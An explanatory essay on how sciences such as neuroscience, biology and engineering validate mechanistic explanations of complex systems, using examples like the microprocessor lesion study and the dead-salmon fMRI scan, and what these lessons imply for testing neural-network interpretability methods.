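# How mature sciences validate explanations of complex systems, and what this means for AI interpretability

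## What is a mechanistic explanation, and what would show that one is right?

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by describing its parts, what each part does and how the parts fit together. For example, blood circulates because the heart pumps it, valves stop it from flowing back, and the vessels form a loop. Much of physiology, neuroscience and engineering consists of looking for such explanations and deciding which to believe. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, is a much younger field with a similar aim. Developers can measure everything inside these networks, which power chatbots and image recognisers, but mostly cannot explain how they arrive at a given answer.

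After about a decade of debate over rival definitions of "mechanism", many philosophers of science adopted a minimal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. A mechanism need not be a machine or be confined to one place, and it may contain feedback loops.

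### A cash register

An old mechanical cash register has a row of wheels, each with the digits 0 to 9 on its rim. The right-hand wheel shows units, the next tens, the next hundreds. Pressing a number key turns a wheel by that many steps. When a wheel passes from 9 to 0, a tooth on its side moves the wheel to its left forward one step.

Suppose the display reads 89 and the clerk enters 12. The units wheel moves two steps, from 9 through 0 to 1, and on the way its tooth pushes the tens wheel from 8 to 9. The clerk's 1 in the tens column then moves the tens wheel from 9 to 0, and its tooth pushes the hundreds wheel to 1, so the display reads 101.

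The register's keys, wheels and teeth are the parts, and turning and pushing are their operations. The organisation is the order of the wheels and the placing of the teeth, without which the same pieces could not add. Because the behaviour to be explained is addition, the mechanism includes only the pieces that help the register add, which excludes the paint on its case. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), give the example of a stopped clock, whose working parts people can pick out only because they first imagine it running.

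A list of every total the register has ever shown would describe its behaviour without explaining it. Philosophers call a description of inputs and outputs alone a phenomenal model. Mechanistic explanation also differs from bottom-up explanation, which means trying to derive the behaviour of the whole from the properties and connections of its parts. A repairer who knows that registers add can start by asking where the carrying happens. Someone working from the bottom up would start with the wheels and teeth and have to discover that the register adds.

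### Levels of description

Engineers can describe a computer as transistors, as logic gates or as a program. Each is a level of description, a scale with its own vocabulary. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for anything that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them, as Marr did, with a cash register. The computational level is what the system computes, here addition. The algorithmic level is the procedure and the way the numbers are written, such as decimal digits with a carry, binary or Roman numerals. The implementation level is the physical material, such as steel wheels or silicon.

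An answer at one level narrows the possible answers at the others but seldom determines them. A binary adder also adds 89 and 12 to get 101, turning 1011001 and 0001100 into 1100101, but its procedure doesn't use a tens wheel. So a claim such as "this network does addition" can be correct without specifying the procedure. He and his co-authors think every study should state the level of its main claim. In their view, most interpretability research so far has dealt with implementation.

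Marr's levels are three kinds of question about the same system. Philosophers of mechanism also use "level" to describe how parts relate to wholes. The tooth is a level below the wheel because it is one of the wheel's working parts. We can keep adding lower levels by asking how each part does its job.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation. Text or an image enters as a list of numbers. Each artificial neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, is an input to the next layer. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Language models also contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text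 to another. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction reduces the error on examples.

The obvious parts of this system are the neurons, and early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons might stand for single things, such as the colour red or a vertical edge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers lost that hope as networks grew. Many researchers now suspect that networks store their concepts "in superposition", with each concept spread over many neurons. The activations of a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a pattern of activity, often a direction in that space, that researchers take to stand for something. When a layer has many neurons, the space has room for far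 more nearly perpendicular directions than there are neurons. Researchers also use "feature" for the thing in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge itself, but here the word always means the internal pattern.

Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active. The experimenter chooses the size of the set, and a larger set tends to split one feature into several finer ones. There is no agreed way to tell which version is right. Williams and colleagues doubt that one version has to be right, since biologists use many ways of dividing up an organism, each for its own purpose.

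A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Researchers commonly test such a claim with two kinds of intervention, which are deliberate changes to part of a system made to see what depends on it. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, for example by fixing its output at zero or at its average, much as biologists lesion tissue or knock out a gene. Activation patching replaces an internal value on one input with the value from another. A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on "The Colosseum is in the city of", copy one internal value from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Researchers also run the proposed circuit in place of the full network and measure how closely the two outputs match, which is called the explanation's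 faithfulness.

### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

The least an explanation can do is fit the data already in hand. Fit counts for little on its own, because quite different mechanisms can produce identical data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* contains a small algebraic example. Let X be an input to some system, Y the activity of an internal part, and Z the output, with U and V standing for unmeasured influences. One account of the system is

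Y = aX + U  
Z = bX + cY + V

Here the input affects the output partly through Y. Now substitute the first equation into the second:

Y = aX + U  
Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V

The second pair of equations has exactly the same solutions as the first, so passively measuring X, Y and Z cannot favour either. Intervening on Y can. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, the first account implies that forcing Y up by one unit while leaving X alone will raise Z by three. The second implies that Z will not move, because Y has no effect on Z. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable when it is the only one of the kind under consideration that fits the available evidence. Here the correlations fit both accounts, so neither is identifiable from them. An explanation can also be tested against a null model, which is a comparison system that lacks the mechanism in question, such as a network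 with random weights. If the explanation fits the null model equally well, its fit to the original system is not evidence for that mechanism.

Predicting unseen data is better evidence for an explanation than fitting known data. The rule about carrying gives the total for a sum the clerk has never entered, which a list of past totals cannot do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this fruitfulness and compare it to testing a machine-learning model on examples held back from its training. A harder test is to look for the cases most likely to break the explanation. But something can predict well without being part of the mechanism. A falling barometer predicts storms without causing them, and the decimal and binary adders agree on every sum anyone will ever try, though they work differently.

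We can tell these cases apart by considering interventions, which are the basis of the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation. According to the summary in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016), causal information explains because we can use it to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, we can work out from the mechanistic account of the register that 89 plus 12 would come out as 91 if somebody filed the carrying tooth off the units wheel, but we can't work this out from the list of old totals.

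Woodward is strict about what counts as an intervention. Suppose the aim is to learn whether X causes Y. The intervention must

- take sole control of X, cutting it off from its usual causes;
- not affect Y by any route that bypasses X;
- not itself result from something that affects Y by another route;
- leave the other causes of Y as they were.

A drug trial without a placebo group violates the second condition, because being given a pill may help patients regardless of what it contains. An experimenter who sets a barometer's needle to match the measured air pressure violates the third, and the needle's position will still correlate with storms.

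Even a clean intervention leaves some questions unanswered. Removing the axle stops the register from adding, but the axle does not do the carrying. Showing that a part makes a difference therefore does not establish its causal role, meaning the operation it performs. Redundancy can lead to the opposite mistake of overlooking a part that matters. When several parts or pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour, removing one changes nothing, even if that one had been producing the behaviour. Woodward's account, at least in its early form, also does not specify which level of explanation to prefer. Franklin-Hall points out that it can show high-level causes to be genuine without showing that they ever explain better than physical ones.

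The strongest evidence comes from repairing, replacing or rebuilding the part. If a mechanic fits a new tooth, designed from the explanation alone, and 89 plus 12 gives 101 again, the explanation of what the tooth does is well supported. But the replacement may not work the way the original did. A silicon adder wired into the same case would also give the right totals. For this reason, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match, layer by layer.

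This order is a rough one. A prediction about new data that everyone expected to fail can be worth more than a careless ablation.

### When does a part belong to the mechanism?

Woodward's conditions deal with one thing causing another. The relation of a part to a whole is different, and in 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for it called mutual manipulability. Under this test, we can conclude that a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if the part lies inside the system, some change to the part's activity changes the behaviour, and some change to the behaviour changes the part's activity.

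Craver and colleagues illustrate the test with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away from a touch on the head. An experimenter can disable a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML and see whether the worm still reverses, or stimulate the neuron with a current and see whether the worm reverses untouched. She can also tap the head and record whether the neuron fires as the worm retreats. If changing the neuron doesn't affect the behavior and triggering the behavior doesn't affect the neuron, the neuron is irrelevant to the behavior. If only one affects the other, the test is inconclusive, because Craver offered it only as a sufficient condition.

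Critics argued that the third condition makes no sense. The worm's retreat partly consists of its neurons firing, so nobody can alter the retreat and then see whether the firing follows. Changing one already changes the other, which breaks Woodward's rules. In their 2021 reply, Craver and his co-authors conceded the point about wording and redescribed the experiments. In the top-down experiment, the experimenter manipulates the input, the tap, and then measures both the neuron and the final movement. Together with the disabling and stimulating experiments, these measurements show that the neuron lies causally between tap and movement.

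They also required that the activity the experimenter imposes match, in kind and in range, the activity that occurs naturally. Suppose a tap makes the neuron fire in oscillating bursts, while the experimenter drives it with a steady 80 pulses a second. Both count as "activation", but the results show the effects of different firing patterns. Overstimulation can also kill the neuron, whereas brushing the worm's head raises the firing rate without killing it. The same concern applies when a researcher patches in an activation far outside the values a network normally produces.

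Some philosophers think the repair gives up too much. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that it reduces the part-whole relation to ordinary causal mediation, and *Manipulationist New Mechanism* proposes instead that scientists infer the component because it best explains what they observed. Mediation still seems to cover most of what someone wants to know when they ask whether a component matters to a behaviour.

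### True, understandable, useful

An explanation can be true, easy to understand, or useful without being the other two. Philosophers of mechanism distinguish a "how-possibly" account, which describes parts that could produce the behaviour, from a "how-actually-enough" account, which describes the parts that do produce it. They say "enough" because no model includes every detail, and how accurate a model must be depends on its purpose.

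The complete list of a network's weights and multiplications is true, but no human being can follow it. Conversely, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several studies in which plausible explanations of networks turned out to be incomplete, or to correspond to nothing inside the network. Researchers have also tried using features from sparse autoencoders for practical jobs such as making a network unlearn something, and a feature might be useful for that job even if its label is wrong. Engineers deal with this by fixing a context of use, the specific decision a model must support, before they judge the model. They then validate the model by checking that it matches the real system well enough for that purpose. Verification is a separate check that the model's equations or code ran correctly, whether or not they match reality.

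### Why look to older sciences?

Interpretability researchers can record any activation in a model, repeat any run exactly and intervene anywhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their position to that of a physicist who knows every particle and force exactly and can move each atom at will. Despite this access, researchers cannot tell by reading the weights what a large model will do or why, so they rely on conjecture and experiment, as natural scientists do, even though the model is a purely mathematical object.

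Neuroscientists have already faced this problem on a smaller scale. They have the full wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, but as He and colleagues note, the diagram was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. Two researchers also tested neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor, whose design provides the ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the methods being tested. Biologists and engineers have also had models that fitted well and then failed.

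Interpretability already has disputes where this experience is needed. Two teams each published what looked like a valid explanation of how the same network performs an algorithmic task. The mechanisms they proposed are incompatible, and the field has no agreed procedure for choosing between them.

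## Can the methods recover a mechanism that is already known?

When two explanations of the same network disagree, researchers can't look up the right answer, but they can test the methods behind the explanations on a system whose workings are already known. Chemists test instruments in the same way, using samples they mixed themselves. If a method gets a known mechanism wrong, researchers have little reason to trust it on an unknown one. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the unknown system may be more complex or built differently.

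### A broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik was a biologist who studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers in his field were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, yet they seemed to understand less as they learned more facts. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Lazebnik followed his school mathematics teacher's advice to try an approach on a problem with a known solution. He imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio, which had about a hundred components, with the methods they use on cells.

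The biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, sort the parts by colour and shape, and start removing them. A postdoc finds that removing one wire stops the music, because the wire connects the radio to a long extendable object. He names this object the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs. An engineer would probably recognise two aerials for different wavebands and the switch between them. The removal experiments are sound, but they never lead anyone to the idea of an aerial.

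The biologists' catalogue of parts sometimes helps with repairs, because a burnt-out component looks different from a working one and anybody can replace it. But the radio also has tunable parts, and a badly tuned part looks normal and is connected normally. Lazebnik thought a trained repairman would succeed here because engineers have a precise, shared language for describing circuits. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols, so engineers all read it the same way and can spot a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. It also gives quantities, such as the capacity of each capacitor, from which they can calculate what the radio should do. Lazebnik complained that biologists instead put a favourite protein in the middle of the page and joined it to everything else with arrows.

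An explanation is easier to prove wrong when it includes quantities. A biochemist who calculates the rate of a process and then measures a different one knows that something is missing, and may find a new enzyme by looking for it. An arrow between two proteins is compatible with almost any measurement. Michael (2025), in *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?*, credits Lazebnik's plea for a standard, quantitative language with leading to biology's ontologies, the controlled vocabularies that databases now share. These ontologies standardize the language but don't by themselves make it quantitative.

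Lazebnik's biologists were imaginary, and his own radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost its circuit diagram. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, objected that nobody designed organisms. He imagined aliens who measure every signal in a smartphone and still can't explain why its keys follow the QWERTY order, a relic of typewriters. To explain it, they would have to compare many phones and come across an old typewriter. He also noted that programmers write new apps without understanding the electronics, and that biologists can now edit genomes with similarly partial knowledge. These are good points, but they don't address whether biologists' methods can recover a mechanism. The aliens can work out how the keyboard functions without knowing where its layout came from, and a successful genome edit shows only that the biologists knew enough to make that edit.

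### A chip in place of a brain

Fifteen years after the radio essay, the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of the test. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) and all their connections. A simulator based on this map reports the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire without noise, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second.

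Jonas and Kording used three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) in place of an animal's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so the games ran through their opening seconds by themselves.

Electrical engineering students learn what a good explanation of such a chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. Small stores called registers hold the numbers in use, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. A one-bit adder that receives 1 and 1 outputs 0 and carries 1, just as the cash register carries in decimal. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of neuroscience's methods would lead towards this description.

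### What the methods returned

Jonas and Kording started with the wiring. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) had introduced their method for grouping components by their connections and positions. They tried it on the part of the chip that contains three registers, and it sorted the transistors into types. One type retains a value between ticks of the clock, two mostly invert signals, and another controls when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. The 2014 paper presented these as types a computer architect would recognise. By 2017, Jonas and Kording considered the same result impressive only on the surface, because the chip has one physical kind of transistor and the groups don't bring anyone close to understanding how the chip works. Both verdicts are fair, since an engineer can recognise the groups, but only because she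 already knows what a register is for. Still, the simulator could not have been built without the wiring map.

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, a plot of how fast it fires against some property of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on, and plotted its spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently sent to the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. None of the five they published as examples directly sets a pixel's brightness, so an engineer would reject the obvious reading that they do. Jonas and Kording suspected that the curves reflected differences between stages of the game.

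They then looked at the joint activity of 64 transistors. Most pairs were hardly correlated, but a comparison with shuffled data showed that treating the transistors as independent predicted very poorly how many would switch together. Recordings from brains show the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong collective activity, and neuroscientists hope to use it to learn how neurons interact. The chip produces similar statistics even though its interactions are very simple.

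Many brain recordings sum the activity of a whole region. To imitate them, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over patches of the chip and smoothed the result. The traces looked much like brain signals. Each patch had its own rhythms, and the power at each frequency roughly followed a power law, which neuroscientists often take as a sign that a system organises itself near a critical point. An engineer would see the rhythms as side effects of repetitive computation, and criticality has little to do with how a processor works.

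They also applied Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of X improves a forecast of Y based on Y's own past, to the same regional traces. Some of the links it found were real, such as the decoder's effect on the chip's status bits and the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it also indicated communication between two halves of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone without the engineer's diagram could not tell the true links from the false ones.

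The last method analyzed all the transistors together. Jonas and Kording approximated the chip's activity as a combination of six components, much as a sparse autoencoder does with a network's activations. They chose six by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. When they compared the components with 25 signals that engineers had already identified in the chip, some matched the two phases of its clock, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but every computer has a clock, and detecting it doesn't explain how this chip adds numbers. Jonas and Kording could also tell what the components represented only because they had the list of known signals for comparison, and interpretability researchers have no such list for a language model.

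### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

Jonas and Kording got their best-known result by lesioning the chip. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

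(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

A researcher who applied the usual logic of lesion studies to the 186 might conclude that she had found the transistors for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording called that conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, that any program may use.

The cash register shows how such a pattern can arise. Suppose somebody breaks the tooth that carries from the tens wheel to the hundreds wheel. Nobody will notice in a sweet shop where no bill reaches 100, but in a furniture shop the register will keep giving wrong totals. An investigator who has visited only these two shops could conclude that the tooth is specific to furniture, when in fact it carries tens into hundreds whatever the shop sells. If she then visited a jeweller, she would find the same errors there and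 see that her classification was wrong. In the same way, the opening of Donkey Kong may use an operation that the openings of the other two games don't happen to need.

The 1,565 transistors with no effect are just as easy to misread. The test stopped at the first frame, so it could not detect a transistor that matters only later. Each lesion also forced a transistor on rather than truly removing it. This makes no difference while the transistor would have been on anyway, and at other times it sends a signal that the chip would not have produced.

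A researcher can make the same mistake by ablating part of a neural network, finding that one of three tested tasks suffers, and naming the part after that task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating the operation that a component is thought to perform before testing it. The hypothesis should predict which other quantities will change and which will stay the same. If the hypothesis is that a tooth is "for furniture", it predicts errors in furniture shops. The hypothesis that the tooth carries tens into hundreds makes more specific predictions, which an investigator can check in an afternoon: totals below 100 will stay correct in every shop, and a sweet shop's register will fail on the first bill that crosses 100.

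### How fair was the test?

Jonas and Kording conceded that lesions could have produced more meaningful results if the chip had run a program that isolated a single function, for instance by repeating one mathematical operation at every step. It should have been possible to write such a program. They kept to the games because neuroscientists cannot make a brain run custom code. That was reasonable for a paper about neuroscience, but it left out one of the most promising experiments. Interpretability researchers are better placed because they can give a network any input they like, though they can't be sure in advance that an input uses only one operation.

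The study also had no scoring system. Jonas and Kording judged for themselves whether each result amounted to a satisfying understanding, and they tried the methods one after another without a hypothesis to guide them. They acknowledged that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures do what, and that more data would not have made up for it. That seems right, but it offers little help to anyone studying a system for which no such theory exists. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a response from Stanford's neuroscience institute, raises the same difficulty, noting that an engineer can describe a chip module by module, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a hierarchy of them.

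A chip may also not be a good stand-in for a brain. Brains are noisy and redundant, and they evolved, while a small team designed the 6502 over a few years. Jonas and Kording accepted that these differences call for caution, but saw little reason to expect their methods to do better on brains. Their argument is persuasive for most of the methods, because the chip should be the easier case. It is less persuasive for methods that average over many cells, which may suit a brain, where cells share the work, better than a chip, where a single transistor can stop everything.

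### Putting a number on it

Kording later returned to the chip with a narrower question whose answers could be scored. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022), Wang and Kording disturbed the transistors one at a time and recorded which others changed within half a tick of the clock. This gave them a measured list of which transistor affects which. They then tested how well several methods could predict the list from recordings of the undisturbed chip alone.

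Even the measured list depended on timing. Disturbing transistor 452 changed many others at one moment and hardly any at another. Disturbing transistor 134 changed nothing at the moment tested, although wires connect it to other transistors. So the wiring alone could not have supplied the answer key. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), which lists the chip among the test cases for causal methods, also notes this limitation.

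The usual measure of accuracy made every method look good. It is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen causal pair above a randomly chosen non-causal one, so chance is 0.5. Simple correlation scored 0.87 on Donkey Kong. But causal pairs are rare, with about 300 among 36,000 pairs in one stretch of the recording. A method that caught 90% of those causal pairs and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others would report 270 real links and 1,785 false ones, so only about 13% of the links it reported would be real.

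Average precision captures this problem, because it measures how many of the pairs near the top of a method's ranking are really causal. Wang and Kording report these averages for Donkey Kong:

| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| VAR-LiNGAM (a statistical causal model) | 0.08 |
| Correlation | 0.13 |
| Mutual information | 0.13 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 |
| Neural network trained on known causal pairs | 0.48 |

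Guessing would score around 0.01, so the standard methods do detect something. The trained network did far better, and it still scored 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders without further training. However, it learned from thousands of disturbance experiments on the other half of the same chip. Neuroscientists rarely have comparable data, and a researcher who can intervene that freely could often just measure the effects directly. Even a perfect list of effects would not explain the chip, because it would show which parts affect which without identifying the operations they carry out, such as addition.

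### Networks with a planted mechanism

Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can build a neural network around a mechanism of their own choosing. In 2023 Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform. For example, a program might read a string of letters and report, at each position, what share of the letters so far were x. One step marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. A second step, which an attention head can perform, averages the marks up to the current position. After compiling the program, a researcher knows which component does the marking and which does the averaging. Thurnherr and Scheurer's TracrBench (2024) extends the approach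 to a larger set of programs.

Scoring a method on such a network is simple. If the true circuit has five components and the method identifies six, four of them correctly, it has found four-fifths of the circuit and a third of its answer is wrong. This score doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the result satisfying, which is an improvement on the chip study.

A compiled network is unusual, though, because nothing in it came from training. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues addressed this with InterpBench, a set of more realistic transformers that they trained to contain a given circuit. In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, intended as a common standard for evaluating the field's methods.

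*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that Tracr, TracrBench and InterpBench test whether a method can locate a circuit, but not whether anyone can then explain what its components do. In the terms of the chip study, a method could get full marks for listing every transistor in the adder, even if its user then labelled them all "Donkey Kong". The paper introduces a benchmark, built on InterpBench, that checks language-model agents' explanations of a circuit's components against the original program. This is much closer to what Jonas and Kording were asking of neuroscience.

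Success on planted mechanisms may not carry over to networks that acquired their mechanisms in ordinary training. A RASP program consists of clean, separate steps because a person wrote it, and people tend to design interpretability methods to look for such steps. Ordinary training may instead spread one operation over many components, or duplicate it. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm in a circuit stayed fairly stable during training while the components that carried it out changed. A benchmark with one fixed list of correct components doesn't test whether a method can handle these cases.

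Wang and Kording's paper contains a small test of this kind of transfer. Besides the chip, they trained their method on simulated brain scans with known connections. Its average precision was around 0.9 on most of the simulations, including some it had not trained on, but it did noticeably worse on three whose dynamics were very different from the training examples. Those three were still from the same collection of simulations, so the step from a compiled program to a large language model could easily be bigger.

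Nobody wrote the program that a naturally trained network runs, so there is no known mechanism to check an explanation against. One substitute is a circuit that researchers have already worked out by hand, such as the set of attention heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023 for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. But if a new method finds the same heads, that shows only that it agrees with the earlier analysis, and both could be wrong. Another substitute is to disturb each component and measure the effect, as Jonas and Kording did with a microprocessor. This reliably shows which components affect which, under the chosen disturbance and on the chosen inputs, but researchers still have to hypothesize what operation each component performs.

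## How can we tell a finding from an artefact of the analysis?

When researchers have no known mechanism to check an explanation against, they can still test their method on a system that they know lacks the kind of mechanism it is meant to detect. The best-known test of this kind used a dead fish. If the method gives a positive result on such a system, its results on other systems deserve little trust until someone finds out why.

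### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. Functional MRI (fMRI) uses blood oxygen levels as a rough guide to brain activity and divides the scanned volume into small boxes called voxels. For about six minutes, the researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person must have been feeling. They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, as they would for a human volunteer.

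The analysis found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. These voxels had passed a threshold of p < 0.001, which a voxel containing only noise passes about one time in a thousand. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so if all of them contained only noise, about 130 would still pass.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 130,000 voxels, 0.05 becomes about 0.0000004. This keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole image, the family-wise error rate, below 5%. But neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, so the 130,000 tests aren't independent, and the Bonferroni threshold misses real effects. Researchers more often use a correction that accounts for the image's smoothness, or one that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false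 positives among the reported results. When Bennett and colleagues applied both corrections to the salmon, no active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

Every major fMRI software package already offered corrections for multiple comparisons, but many researchers didn't use them. Bennett and colleagues examined 490 fMRI papers from five journals in 2008 and found that only 347 used a correction. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 posters did. Some researchers chose which comparisons to correct based on the results.

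### Choosing and measuring on the same data

A correction limits how many voxels pass by chance, but it doesn't make the measurements from those voxels accurate. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that researchers were reporting stronger links between brain activity and personality than their measurements should have allowed. A measure that gives different results on different days can't correlate perfectly with anything. Suppose a personality scale has a reliability of 0.8 and fMRI a reliability of 0.7. Even if the underlying relationship is perfect, the expected correlation is √(0.8 × 0.7), or just under 0.75. Vul and colleagues collected 274 significant correlations from 55 articles, and many were higher than that, including one of 0.96 from Sander and colleagues (2005).

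Vul and colleagues asked researchers how they had chosen their voxels and received answers about 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels whose activity correlated with a personality score, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data, a practice neuroscientists call circular analysis.

A made-up study of 15 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise shows what goes wrong. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.76, positive or negative, to pass p < 0.001. About ten voxels will pass by chance. The average strength of those ten correlations can't be below 0.76, because the researcher has discarded every voxel below that threshold. If she scans 15 new people and measures the same ten voxels, the correlation will probably be close to zero.

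Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the published correlations were grossly inflated but mostly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. The made-up study partly supports him. With 100 people, a correlation needs to reach only about 0.32 to pass, so voxels that passed by luck would show much smaller correlations. A stricter correction raises the threshold and makes the surviving correlations more exaggerated. Nichols and Poline, in their *Commentary on Vul et al.* (2009), thought the original argument was overstated and said it came down to points neuroimagers already knew. Even if neuroimagers did know them, more than half of the articles in the survey had used the circular method.

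Interpretability researchers can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a researcher searches 70,000 features for the one that best separates true sentences from false ones, then reports its accuracy on those same sentences. Some of that accuracy will be luck, and she can find out how much by testing the feature on new sentences.

### Faults in the software, and seventy teams

Researchers who did correct their results trusted their software to do it properly. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested that software in *Cluster failure*, using real scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million analyses on randomly composed groups, treating the scans as though the people had been performing tasks. Since nobody had performed a task, any significant result was a false positive. A method with a nominal error rate of 5% should have produced false positives in about 5% of the analyses.

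The three leading packages met this standard when they tested single voxels but failed it when they tested clusters, the more popular method. A cluster test applies a threshold to every voxel, then checks whether the groups of neighbouring voxels that pass are larger than noise would produce. The result depends on mathematical assumptions about the noise. *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, a response to the study, agrees that cluster tests fail when the first threshold is too lenient, but argues that they fail only then. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund and his co-authors narrowed a sentence that readers could take as an overstatement, so that it questioned "a number of" fMRI studies and the interpretation of weakly significant results. They answered further criticisms of their experimental designs in *Cluster failure revisited* (2018).

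Even with sound software, an analyst must make many choices, such as how much to smooth the image and where to set thresholds. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans and the same nine hypotheses, fixed in advance. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. The differences substantially affected their conclusions, which readers could not have seen from one team's analysis alone.

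### Did the remedies help?

Each remedy deals with a different problem. Corrections limit false positives from repeated testing. Held-out data, set aside until the researcher has chosen what to measure, prevents circular analysis. Larger samples reduce the effect of chance on any one result. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the data, stops researchers from adjusting the analysis until it gives the result they want. The experiment with 70 teams suggests that fixing the hypotheses is not enough, because the analysis can still vary. Even a preregistered analysis is only one of many reasonable ones, so Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues call for researchers to run and report several.

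The evidence that practice improved is mixed. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 papers from 2017 and found that only 4.4% reported uncorrected results. An earlier survey of papers from 2007 to 2012 found 41%, but two others, of papers from 2010 and 2011, found 19% and 6%. The size of the fall therefore depends heavily on which papers the surveyors chose.

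Other habits barely changed. Of the 270 papers in Yeung's survey that used cluster tests, 53% either set a more lenient first threshold than experts recommended or did not report it, compared with about 61% in an earlier survey. Users of FSL, a software package with the lenient threshold as its default, hardly improved. The median sample was 33 people, close to the 28.5 that another survey had found for 2015. Yeung concluded that practice had not really changed since the early 2010s, which seems too harsh about corrections but fair about the other practices. His survey covers only what researchers did, so it can't show whether their findings became more reliable, or whether preregistration and held-out data helped.

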